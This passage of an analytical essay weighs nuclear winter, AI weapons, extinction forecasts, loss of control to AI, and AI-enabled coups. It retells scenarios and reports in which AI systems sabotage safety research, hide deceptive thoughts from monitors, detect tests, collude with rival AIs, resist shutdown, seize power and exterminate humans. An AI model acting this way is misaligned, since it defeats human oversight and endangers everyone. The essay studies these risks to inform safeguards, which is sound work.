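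Robock and two colleagues replied that the suburb contained much less to burn than a dense Indian or Pakistani city, that strong winds in the simulation had kept a firestorm from forming, and that the simulation covered only 40 minutes, while a real city would burn for hours. The Los Alamos group ran the model again with more fuel and still found that little soot rose that high. Neither side can test its result on a real city, and the cities that burned in the Second World War are poor guides to modern ones made of concrete, steel and plastic.

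The disagreement is easier to understand if one writes the soot as a product:

soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of fuel burned × soot per tonne burned × share that rises high enough.

If a modeller overestimates each of the five factors by a factor of two, no single error is outrageous, but the total is 32 times too high. An estimate of 150 million tonnes should then have been less than 5 million, and the largest war in the table would cool the world no more than the smallest. Underestimates multiply in the same way.

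The National Academies report, published in June 2025, did not settle the argument. According to the Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, the report's committee divided the research into successive steps to find the gaps in each. It found some of the largest uncertainties in how fires burn and what they emit, and others in how people and economies respond. Fuel is mapped less well in cities than in the countryside, and nobody knows how well rubble burns. Another major unknown is how quickly rain would remove the soot. The committee wants several independent teams to run the same cases and compare results, as climate scientists do for global warming.

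The National Academies study also criticised the war scenarios in earlier research. Many used tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than now exist, and some assumed that each side would fire everything. The committee thinks each side is more likely to fire about half its arsenal. It suggests that future studies model cases with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. At the launch, panel members urged researchers to look less at extremes and more at the "realm of possible outcomes" (Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*).

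By that standard, the 4,400 weapons in Xia and colleagues' worst case is a high number. It is more than all nine nuclear states now deploy together, and the scenario assumes that every weapon hits an urban target, whereas a real attack would also aim at missile silos and remote bases. This is good reason to treat five billion deaths as an upper estimate. There is less reason to discount the estimate of about two billion, because that case assumes 500 weapons, only a quarter of the committee's largest number.

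Even if Los Alamos is right about the soot, a war between the United States and Russia could still cause a famine. Both countries export a lot of grain, and poor importing countries would lose that grain along with much of the world's shipping and finance. Deaths in the hundreds of millions therefore seem plausible on either view. Whether the toll reaches billions depends on the physics of the soot, which is still unresolved.

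### What AI would add

AI might make a nuclear war more likely, through false warnings and rushed decisions, without making it deadlier, but AI could also add new ways to kill people.

Drones that choose their own targets are the obvious example, though Maas and colleagues doubt they could soon kill a million people by themselves. Cost is not the main obstacle. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns against such weapons, supposes that a small killer drone costs $100 and succeeds half the time. Killing 100,000 people would then take 200,000 drones, or $20 million, which he doubles to $40 million to allow for delivery. At that rate, killing a million people would cost $400 million. An American B61 nuclear bomb costs about $4.9 million, excluding the aircraft that would drop it, so nuclear weapons are cheaper for mass killing, though much harder to obtain.

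Their stronger objection was that too few drones were being made. In 2019 the defence publisher Jane's expected the world to buy only 2,000 attack drones over the next decade, and the civilian market sold about 5 million drones in 2020. Production has since passed the Jane's forecast. Ukrainian officials say that their country alone made over two million drones in 2024. Manufacturing capacity is therefore no longer much of a barrier to killing a million people with drones. However, most of the Ukrainian drones need a human pilot, and armies use them against soldiers along a front, not to hunt civilians on several continents.

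Delivery still limits how many people drones could kill. A drone small enough to be very cheap can't fly far or carry much, so an attacker has to bring huge numbers close to the victims while the defenders shoot them down, jam them and hide. Putting a bigger weapon on each drone helps less than it seems to, because the supply of those weapons then becomes the limit. A state that wants to destroy cities and already has nuclear missiles also gains little from a slower method. Alexey Turchin, who has written about drones as a global risk, thinks they could contribute to a collapse in a very large war but not cause extinction. These limits are stronger evidence that drones wouldn't cause extinction than that they wouldn't kill a million people.

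Attacks on infrastructure could matter more. Martin lists cyberattacks as one of the two most worrying near-term uses of AI in weapons, because they need little besides software and can spread easily. In one of his scenarios, a virus aimed at an enemy's banks gets into AI systems throughout the economy, and tens of millions of people lose access to money and essential services. He doesn't think this collapse alone would be existential, but the same attack could do far more harm after a nuclear war. If harvests had fallen by half, survival would depend on moving and rationing the remaining food, and a government without power, telephones or working payments would struggle to do either.

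AI could also compress decades of military research into a few years. States may then face weapons that they have no defences against and no experience of controlling. Martin puts this in the intermediate term, more than five years away, because militaries take time to build and buy equipment. He treats greatly improved nuclear weapons, nanoweapons and weapons in orbit as more distant and speculative.

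His other near-term worry is engineered disease. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that flawed safety assessments of AI models may create a false sense of security and so make the use of biological weapons more likely. States have generally shown little interest in these weapons because a contagious disease can infect allies as well as enemies. That danger should restrain governments, but the Soviet Union still ran a large biological weapons programme, and the danger might not deter a terrorist group.

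### The 60 Second War

Martin combines these dangers in a story he calls "The 60 Second War". The United States and China both believe that a lead of a few months in AGI could bring lasting dominance. Each automates its weapons research and much of its command system. New weapons enter mass production almost as fast as AI can design them, and both sides are no longer sure their nuclear forces would survive a first strike. Both build biological or self-replicating weapons as a last deterrent.

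China then invades Taiwan, perhaps to seize its chip plants, and the United States intervenes. AI systems run the fighting too fast for people to follow it or recall their forces. Drone swarms release disease, cyberattacks cripple whole countries, and one side finally attacks the other's population. The few survivors live in scattered bands on a planet that may no longer be able to support them.

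Martin gives the scenario 4 out of 10 for likelihood and 9 out of 10 for severity, where 10 means certain existential catastrophe. He gives a second scenario, in which a faulty Russian monitoring system sets off a nuclear war with NATO, 5 for likelihood and 7 for severity. He meant these intuitive scores only to help decide what to study first, and a 4 does not mean a 40 per cent chance. In scoring both scenarios, he assumed a world ten to twenty years ahead in which AI has spread through the economy without escaping human control.

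We learn little from the 9 for severity, because Martin wrote the war to be far worse than a nuclear one. It matters more whether anyone would build and use such weapons. He calls this the most contentious part of his story, since they serve no clear military purpose and could kill the people who released them. The more ordinary nuclear war seems a better guide to what governments should fear. It needs no new weapons, and Martin thinks that nuclear winter alone would probably not cause extinction.

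### RAND's attempt to find a route to extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, 2025) examines whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. The researchers started from the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, disease and climate change. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, summarised it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* for Scientific American.

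Nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to kill everyone. Even an AI that launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads could not hit everyone directly. If it aimed at the places with the most to burn, the smoke would still be less than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs threw up. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland.

Disease is a plausible threat, but using it to kill everyone would be hard. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. Engineered disease might come closer to killing everyone, but some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they saw what was happening, and the AI would have to reach them too.

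Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. To cause extinction this way, an AI would have to arrange their production without any government noticing in time.

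To succeed by any of these routes, the team thought, an AI would need four things:

- the aim of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems involved, such as missiles or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep going after human society had collapsed.

An AI that lacked any one of the four would fail. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to, so the team could not rule out extinction.

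The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI would not need to hurry. Once humans had permanently lost control, it could take as long as it liked to kill the last survivors. This is a serious answer to the point about isolated communities, which are safe only if the attacker gives up or breaks down. But it assumes that the AI can maintain itself, which is RAND's fourth condition. The two sides disagree mostly about how likely an AI is to have what it would need, and less about what that is.

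Vermeer's account also considers the three threats separately, but a war might bring several at once. Famine, for example, could drive people out of refuges where they would have avoided a disease. A method based on known dangers also cannot account for weapons that nobody has thought of. Still, the study is useful for thinking about war because none of its routes to extinction could happen by accident. Two governments that started a nuclear war by mistake would not go on to hunt down the remaining survivors.

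### What forecasters expect

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, asked 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, about disasters before 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The median answers, with the experts being those who specialised in the risk in question, were:

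| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction through nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| AI catastrophe | 2% | 12% |
| Extinction through AI | 0.4% | 3% |

The smallest war that Xia and colleagues simulate would kill about 280 million people, or 4 per cent of humanity in their model, which is below the threshold for a catastrophe.

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Their figures imply that about one in 54 nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with one in six AI catastrophes. For experts, the figures are about one in 15 and one in four. These ratios are crude because they come from dividing medians, and a nuclear war started by an AI error doesn't fit neatly into either category.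 But both groups evidently expected most people who survived the first years of a nuclear war to have descendants, and were much less sure of this for an AI catastrophe.

Months of debate did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' forecasts. The forecasts are also dated, because the tournament ended before ChatGPT was released. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025.

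In the institute's later study on nuclear risk, published in 2024, the median expert gave a 4.5 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. Superforecasters gave 1 per cent. Vermeer says forecasters often put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 between 0 and 10 per cent, and he doubts these figures are much use to policymakers. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quoted a description of such estimates as a "gut feeling". That description is fair for any single number, but the comparison between nuclear war and AI is more informative because it reflects a difference in how the two would kill.

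### From billions of deaths to extinction

*Extinction of the human species*, a review from 2025, notes that only some global catastrophes would end in extinction. If a war and the famine it caused killed 90 per cent of today's population, 830 million people would remain, about as many as lived in the mid-eighteenth century; if they killed 99.99 per cent, 830,000 would remain. Maas and colleagues cite analyses which conclude that humanity might survive even losses on that scale.

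Most ways of killing people also become less effective as fewer are left. Missiles run out, and a disease spreads more slowly among small groups that rarely meet. Famine eases as the population falls towards the number that the remaining harvest can feed, and its severity varies by place. In Xia and colleagues' models, Australia and New Zealand do much better than northern countries, though they might have to cope with refugees and the loss of imported fuel and machinery.

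Survivors could still die out later. Maas and colleagues report the counterargument that a shattered population might decline slowly, or rebuild a society with much worse prospects. A bad winter or a local epidemic that would barely affect a large country could wipe out a group of a few hundred. But extinction would take a long run of further misfortunes in every inhabited region, and people in each would be trying to prevent it.

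A disaster could kill everyone more directly only if it left no habitable refuge, or if something kept hunting survivors after the war ended. Governments have little reason to do either, and a collapsed state would lack the means. An AI system that people no longer controlled, and that could run its own power plants and factories, might have both a reason and the means.

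## How humans could lose control to AI systems during the contest

An AI system can hunt down the survivors of a war only if people have already lost control of it, meaning that it acts against their wishes and they can no longer correct or stop it. This can happen without consciousness or malice. Rendall and colleagues point out that a system could harm people just by using resources they need, and that almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and with nobody able to switch the system off. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

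A military contest could cause humans to lose control to AI systems in several ways. A government might be too rushed to check its AI properly. Competition might favour systems that gain power, even if nobody designs them to. Or people might hand over so many decisions to apparently obedient systems that they could never take those decisions back.

### Deploying a system that nobody can verify

Tests show how a system behaves, but many different goals can produce the same good behaviour. According to Rendall and colleagues, the most advanced models can often detect tests, and sometimes change their behaviour in response. A good result may therefore mean that the system is safe, or only that it behaved well because it detected the test.

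*AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes month by month how a race could make losing control to AI systems fatal. The project is a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. The story has two endings, and in the worse one the race continues.

The turning point comes in September 2027. An invented American company, OpenBrain, has built Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. OpenBrain trained Agent-4 mainly to succeed at hard tasks, and could reward honesty only where it could check the answers. As a result, Agent-4 has goals nobody intended: to continue its research, gain influence and avoid shutdown.

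An older model, Agent-3, monitors Agent-4 and finds warning signs. When random noise disrupts copies of Agent-4, they get better at some safety research, as though they had been putting effort into sabotage. Probes of the model's internal activity often pick up thoughts of deception and takeover, but they also give false alarms. The safety team wants to go back to Agent-3. A committee of company and government representatives votes six to four to carry on with Agent-4, because a pause could give China the lead. After quick retraining the warning signs disappear, but the problem is still there.

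Reasonable people could make the same mistake. Suppose the committee starts with a 20 per cent suspicion that Agent-4 is disloyal, and that alarms like these would appear with 90 per cent of disloyal systems and 50 per cent of loyal ones. The alarms should then raise its suspicion only to 31 per cent. Retraining would stop the alarms whether it made the system loyal or taught it to hide better, so their absence would be almost no evidence either way. Better tests would take time to develop, and as in the race model, a small lead leaves little time for safety.

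Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. Agent-5 gains power mostly by giving good advice, until most senior American officials depend on it. Beijing, now three months behind and frightened, offers large concessions for a joint pause, but Washington turns them down because it is winning. In 2028 Agent-5 persuades American commanders that China is building dangerous new weapons, and the Chinese AI makes the same case about the United States in Beijing. Both countries let AI plan their military build-up, and by the end of the year their new factories produce a million robots a month.

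Meanwhile, DeepCent's AI recognises what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same. The two systems have different goals, but they agree to support each other against the humans. In 2029 they offer the two governments a peace plan, under which a jointly designed successor called Consensus-1 will replace them both. Consensus-1 is officially meant to help both countries flourish, but it is actually a compromise between the two AIs' own goals. The arms race ends, poverty and most diseases disappear, and most people conclude that the AI is safe. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 needs more room for its factories and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Drones then find and kill the people in bunkers and submarines, who might have survived an ordinary war.

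The early part of the story is more convincing than the end. Rendall and colleagues report that existing systems knowingly break rules to obtain a reward. The AI Futures Project thinks the story would work even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

The settlement between the AIs is more doubtful. Agent-5 is far stronger than its Chinese counterpart and might prefer to defeat it rather than share. However, the weaker system could expose the plot while people could still shut both AIs down, so Agent-5 has a reason to offer it a share in return for silence. It is harder to see how the two could trust each other to keep the deal. In the scenario, each country replaces its old chips gradually while the other side watches. If one side cheats when 30 per cent of its chips have been replaced, it has to fight the 30 per cent of its own infrastructure that already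 runs the new system. This only works if the AIs can give a successor exactly the goals they choose, which nobody can do today.

War would give a government more reason to keep developing an AI system when it might otherwise pause. A two-month pause risks its lead even in peacetime, and during a war it may also lose soldiers and cities while it waits. It might also connect the system to weapons before finishing the tests. To lower this risk, a government could decide in advance which test results would make it stop, and keep an older, better understood system ready to take over.

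### What the AI Futures Project has changed since

Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. Each added event makes a story less likely. A chain of six events, each with a 70 per cent chance if the earlier ones have happened, has only a 12 per cent chance of occurring, though other chains could lead to the same outcome.

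The scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when he began writing it. During 2025 he and Lifland came to expect slower progress, but they returned to earlier dates in the first months of 2026, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had studied their models and expected a longer wait. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The AI Futures Project's next update moved the dates slightly earlier again. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits the scenario with predicting the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026.

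More importantly, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld, 2026), a follow-up to *AI 2027*, has Agent-4 resist being shut down. In the happier ending of the original, OpenBrain switches Agent-4 off and it does not resist. Kokotajlo conceded in his comments that the original was flawed on this point, and he now thinks such a system would probably find a way to fight back.

Rendall and colleagues argue that if people fear an AI is about to gain the upper hand, and the AI expects them to shut it down, each has a reason to strike first even if both would rather cooperate. A government that plans to race now and stop at the first sign of trouble may find it has waited too long.

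### Competition that favours power-seeking systems

People could lose control to AI systems even without one brilliant schemer like Agent-4. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition could gradually produce dangerous systems whatever their developers intended.

Evolution by natural selection needs variation, some form of inheritance, and differences in how well each variant spreads. Hendrycks thinks AI meets all three conditions. Developers build many different models, they base new ones on the designs and data of old ones, and companies and armies adopt whichever work best. He therefore expects traits that help a system spread, including deception and the pursuit of power, to become more common. Animals sometimes help their relatives, or others who can return the favour, but Hendrycks doubts that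 such cooperation would protect people, because AI systems are not our relatives and may one day gain little by trading with us.

The more often armies replace their AI systems, the faster those with a tendency to gain power could spread. If 1 per cent of all systems have this tendency, and each round of replacement produces 10 per cent more copies of each such system than of each of the others, they will make up half of all systems after about 48 rounds. That would take about half a century if armies replaced their systems once a year, but less than a year if they did so every week.

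If inspectors find and remove 10 per cent of the power-seeking systems in each round, the multiplier is 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and these systems' share slowly falls. If inspectors find only 5 per cent, the share still rises, although it takes about 104 rounds to reach half. The share stays constant if they remove one in eleven. Fairly modest screening can therefore outweigh a modest selective advantage, as long as people carry it out in every round.

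The best reason for optimism is that people choose which AI systems to keep. Companies can select obedient models, much as farmers bred docile cattle. But breeders can only select for traits they can see, and they don't always want docility, as fighting dogs show. An army that compares two drone systems will see which one wins more exercises but, unless someone tests for it, may miss that the winner sometimes ignores an order to turn back.

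Hendrycks's argument is therefore strongest where caution gives rivals an advantage. In a war, armies quickly copy the systems that work and the losing ones disappear, so selection speeds up and inspectors have less time to check each system. A military could reduce the danger by counting obedience to recall orders as part of a weapon's performance and rejecting any system that disobeys them, however well it fights.

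In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* (2019), Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger argued that an AI able to improve itself would face rivals, such as other AI projects or governments that might shut it down. Weapons would help it defend itself, attack first or bargain from strength. They would be useful for almost any final goal, so even a benevolent AI might arm itself. How far it went would depend on how quickly it was improving and how many rivals it had. Turchin and Denkenberger expected a superintelligence from a defence programme to develop faster, but with distorted values.

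This applies only to systems that plan far ahead and can act on their plans. A program that recognises tanks in photographs does neither. A system that visibly arms itself also risks being attacked. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 could perhaps stage a coup in December 2027, but it keeps giving advice instead because people might still manage to switch it off.

In a military programme, the wish for weapons comes from the government, so it needs no further explanation. Rendall and colleagues expect states to demand AI that serves their own interests instead of humanity's. Systems that don't seek power will probably lose influence to those that do, which could end in catastrophe even if each system does what its owner wants.

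### Handing over decisions without a revolt

People could also lose control while every system does roughly what its users ask. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagined companies that replace their managers with AI because automated firms grow faster. These firms trade more and more with each other, and their human directors see good profits but no longer understand the business. The automated economy uses up or spoils things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until people cannot survive.

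Humans could lose control to AI systems without anyone planning it. If one company refuses to automate, another takes its customers. Critch called this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning that it reaches the same end whichever companies or machines take part. The same could happen to armies, since a general who insists on approving each decision may lose to one who lets AI systems decide.

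AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that such an outcome still requires the AI systems to fail their owners. Shareholders do not want to suffocate, so an AI that served them would warn them and help them agree on limits. This is a good objection to the most extreme version of the story, but it is weaker for rival states, because two governments can both understand the danger and still be unable to trust each other to stop.

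*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. A state needs workers to tax and soldiers to defend it, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI does the work and the fighting, ordinary people lose that leverage, even if they keep the right to vote. The state may come to resemble an oil monarchy, whose revenue doesn't depend on its citizens. Losing influence in one area can also lead to losing it in another, for example if AI companies use their wealth to influence the laws that govern them.

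The military part of this argument has some historical support. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men and many women in 1918, during a war that required enormous numbers of soldiers and factory workers. Historians disagree about how much the war contributed to this change. A government that fights with drones has less need to offer people political rights in return for their service.

Critics reply that people can live well without being needed, as pensioners and shareholders already do. Citizens who owned the AI companies could collect the profits and ask loyal AI systems how to protect their position. But property rights depend on a state that enforces them, and a state that spends its AI income on citizens has less for weapons than a rival that doesn't. Slower progress doesn't remove the problem. *AI 2040* (AI Futures Project, 2026) recommends a cautious path, yet in that scenario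 only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

Once AI systems make military decisions, it may be hard for people to take those decisions back. Suppose an army has automated its headquarters and no longer trains staff officers. It cannot safely switch back alone if putting people back in command takes longer than an enemy needs to exploit its weakness in the meantime. Training good officers takes years, while an automated enemy may need only hours to attack. Each side could therefore regret automation and still be stuck with it unless both reversed it together.

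People may also trust an AI system with major decisions because it has done well on tasks whose results are easier to check. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's staff gradually come to trust Agent-3's advice on strategy because its short-term recommendations work well. But Agent-3 tends to tell people what they want to hear, so its advice is least reliable where results are hard to measure. A military AI adviser could earn the same misplaced trust by handling logistics well, and then give wrong advice about whether to go to war.

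Wartime emergencies make transfers of control to AI systems easier to justify and harder to reverse. Governments could set expiry dates on these transfers, keep enough trained people to run essential systems, and hold regular exercises with the AI switched off. These precautions cost money and look wasteful until somebody needs them, so rivals would find them easier to maintain if both agreed to do so.

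If a few people still control the AI while everyone else loses power, the result is human dictatorship, not loss of control to AI.

### Whether rival systems would check one another

Many people take some comfort in the idea that other AI systems would stop a rebellious one. A Chinese AI would have a reason to expose an American one that plotted against people, and the two might struggle to cooperate if their goals differed even slightly. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer having several superintelligences because of a related hope that at least a few would be aligned.

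The race ending of *AI 2027* shows how relying on rival AIs to inform on each other can fail. Neither superintelligence is aligned, and each can offer the other more than people can. A government might promise to reward an AI for informing on its rival, but the AI would have to believe that the government would keep its word and not shut it down afterwards. If the AIs accused each other, people would also have to work out which accusation was true.

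Veld's follow-up is a better test because one of its AI systems is aligned with humanity. Three American companies are within a month of each other in AI development, and one of them produces the aligned system, Elara-3. The government has Elara-3 and Agent-4 examine each other. Elara-3 judges Agent-4 correctly, but human scientists find the results ambiguous because Agent-4 has altered its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3. The president orders Agent-4's shutdown anyway.

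By then Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and has allied with DeepCent's AI. It publishes itself online and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance, and more than a dozen accept. This is plausible, because many states would want a way to catch up. After an Iranian drone attack on an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, the United States retaliates but goes no further. This denies the two hostile AIs the world war they had hoped would weaken human society enough for them to take over.

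The other two systems estimate their chance of success at only 10 per cent, so they negotiate with Elara-3 instead. People and Elara-3 keep the Earth and a quarter of outer space, and the other two divide the rest. This deal can be better for people than a fight, even though they would probably win and the deal gives up three-quarters of space. Let the whole of space be worth 1 and a safe Earth be worth E. A fight gives people a 90 per cent chance of having both, which is worth 0.9(E + 1), while the deal is worth E + 0.25. The deal is better if E is greater than 6.5. Someone who cares much more about the people now alive than about distant galaxies should accept it, especially since even a successful war would kill people.

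Veld thinks aligned systems have two advantages in such a contest, because the truth is easier to defend than a lie and people will help a system they trust. Hostile systems have the advantage where attack is easier than defence, and they don't have to ask permission or obey laws. He admits he is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues. Kokotajlo thought the story's events happened too fast and its ending was somewhat too hopeful, but he says similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises. Those exercises show what the players find plausible, which may differ from what AI systems would do.

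In August 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported that hundreds of OpenAI agents had communicated and worked together without permission in an attack on the company Hugging Face. The agents all came from one developer, so this is better evidence of collusion among similar agents than of a pact between rival American and Chinese systems.

Competing programs can also cooperate without communicating. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple pricing algorithms in a simulated market learned to keep prices high and to punish a competitor that undercut them. Payne's war games, in which no model made a serious concession, are evidence against this kind of cooperation. But Payne had given the models the roles of leaders of enemy states, so they had no reason to consider what AI systems might have in common.

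On this evidence, the number of rival systems matters less than how they were built and what they can communicate to each other. They would be more useful as checks if separate teams built them, people monitored every channel between them, and a system could expect a reward for reporting a plot. In a war, enemies would still develop separate systems, but neither side could examine the other's AI or easily compare warnings with the other side.

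### Agreements that would slow the contest

Each of these risks would be smaller if governments had more time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict dangerous AI research and the size of training runs, while keeping today's safe applications available. The coalition would measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, and check compliance by tracking AI chips. The AI Futures Project's plan depends on a similar agreement. In its scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 with an agreement between the two countries, and would have arrived in 2030 without one. The group presents this scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast.

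Limits on chips would not work for ever. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. They think joint safety research might succeed even if other agreements fail, because it raises the chance that whoever builds superintelligence first will know how to align it.

Limits on AI would do much less damage if governments prepared them before a crisis. In Veld's scenario, inspectors cannot yet tell what a working data centre is doing, so the treaty begins by shutting down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The economy suffers badly until new devices can show that a server is not training AI, and those devices are ready in time only because people had already invested in them. Once a war has begun, neither side is likely to admit the other's inspectors.

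## Whether a victor's rule could become permanent

If one side wins the contest and its AI systems still obey it, people stay in charge, though perhaps only a few of them. Many earlier rulers meant their order to last for ever. The Nazis promised a thousand-year Reich, but it lasted twelve years. The rule of a victor with advanced AI would last longer only if AI removed the things that have brought regimes down.

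### What has ended regimes

| Cause | Example | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Death of the leader | Spain became a democracy within three years of Franco's death in 1975 | AI could go on enforcing a dead leader's wishes, or help to keep the leader alive |
| Revolt | Mass protests and strikes brought down the Shah of Iran in 1979 | Surveillance could find organisers early, and machines could replace strikers |
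| Defection | Romania's army changed sides against Nicolae Ceaușescu in 1989 | Robots built to obey one person would not change sides |
| Outside rivals | Allied armies destroyed Nazi Germany | A victor over everyone would have no rivals left |
| Slow change of values | By the late 1980s many Soviet officials no longer believed in the system they ran | Rulers could choose the values of AI systems, and perhaps of children |

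Defection matters most, because the other causes often depend on it. Crowds tend to win when soldiers refuse to fire on them, and a leader's death threatens a regime partly because the successor has to win over the army again. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, warns that a ruler could replace soldiers, officials and workers with machines loyal only to him.

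Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) considers how AI might also stop values from changing. It gives the hypothetical example of Stalin training an AI to imitate his personality, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. It also expects most new minds after AGI to be AI systems, whose preferences are chosen by their makers. A ruler who had designed his subjects to like him could rule without a secret police. Curing old age or choosing the values of human children is much more speculative than automating an army, but a victor could start entrenching his rule without either.

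### How an order could preserve itself

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how such an order might maintain itself. It defines lock-in as a sharp fall in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. This includes orders that nobody can change, as well as those whose rulers could change course but never will.

Suppose a victor wants to preserve a constitution, which could be anything from a bill of rights to one man's list of enemies. On Forethought's summary of the argument, the victor would:

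1. train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal;
2. let that AGI run the country, or build all military and police machines to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building machines that don't;
3. store copies of the AGI's weights in several places;
4. restart the original from time to time, to check whether the working systems have drifted from their first goals as they learned.

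Human institutions have no equivalent of the last step. American judges disagree about what the framers of the US Constitution meant, and they can't ask the framers.

Stored copies protect much better against the loss of individual sites than against a failure that affects every copy. Suppose five sites each have a 1 per cent chance of destruction in any year, and the survivors replace any copy that fails. If the sites fail independently, the chance of losing all five in one year is one in ten billion. But if a design flaw or hack has a one-in-500 chance each year of disabling every copy at once, the order has only a 14 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years.

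A victor could solve these problems in stages. Forethought describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which rulers who are secure for ten years use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty. This works only if the risk of overthrow falls from one stage to the next. If the risk stays at 10 per cent per stage, the rulers have a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and will almost certainly fall eventually. If it starts at 10 per cent and halves at each stage, they have about an 81 per cent chance of never falling.

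A permanent order of this kind fails the control test but would probably pass the industry test. Whether it would pass the population test is less certain than it appears, because a ruler who needs no workers or soldiers also has less practical reason to keep people alive.

### Coups inside the winning country

The citizens of the winning country might not share in the victory. Forethought's report on coups describes several ways a small group, or even one person, could take over a democracy. During a crisis, for example, an army might buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without deciding which comes first. The robots might then obey an illegal order from the head of state.

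The head of an AI company who had replaced most of the staff with obedient AI systems could also order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, one of which might eventually design weapons. In an invented example set in the 2030s, the head of a single American government project does this, and his combat robots surround the White House when the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad.

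Secret loyalties would be hardest to find if one project were far ahead, since nobody else would have the skill to inspect its work. Its leaders might also keep the best hacking, weapons design and political advice to themselves.

Military rivalry makes all of this more likely. A government that fears a foreign enemy has reason to merge its AI projects, restrict access to the best models and field robots quickly. Each measure may help against the enemy but also leaves fewer people able to stop a coup. Forethought recommends buying military AI from several suppliers and ensuring that no one person can direct enough of it to seize power. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when other units stayed out, so separate suppliers would help only if the remaining forces were ready to step in.

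*Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that as strong hacking tools spread rather than stay secret, ever smaller groups could disrupt a state at a critical moment. This might help a group take power, but it would help less in keeping it, because the next group would have the same tools.

Plotters would also face a risk from their own AI. A comment on *AI-enabled coups*, the LessWrong version of the report, argues that they would have to trust AI systems to seize power, with few people left to keep those systems in check. If the systems had goals of their own, they could keep the power for themselves.

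### Whether one country could outgrow the others

A country might also come to dominate without fighting. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a self-described speculative post, starts from the fact that economies growing at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. After AGI, a country could spend its output on more AI workers and robots, which would produce still more output. A larger economy might then grow faster than a smaller one. The post models this as

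Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is time and k sets the pace.

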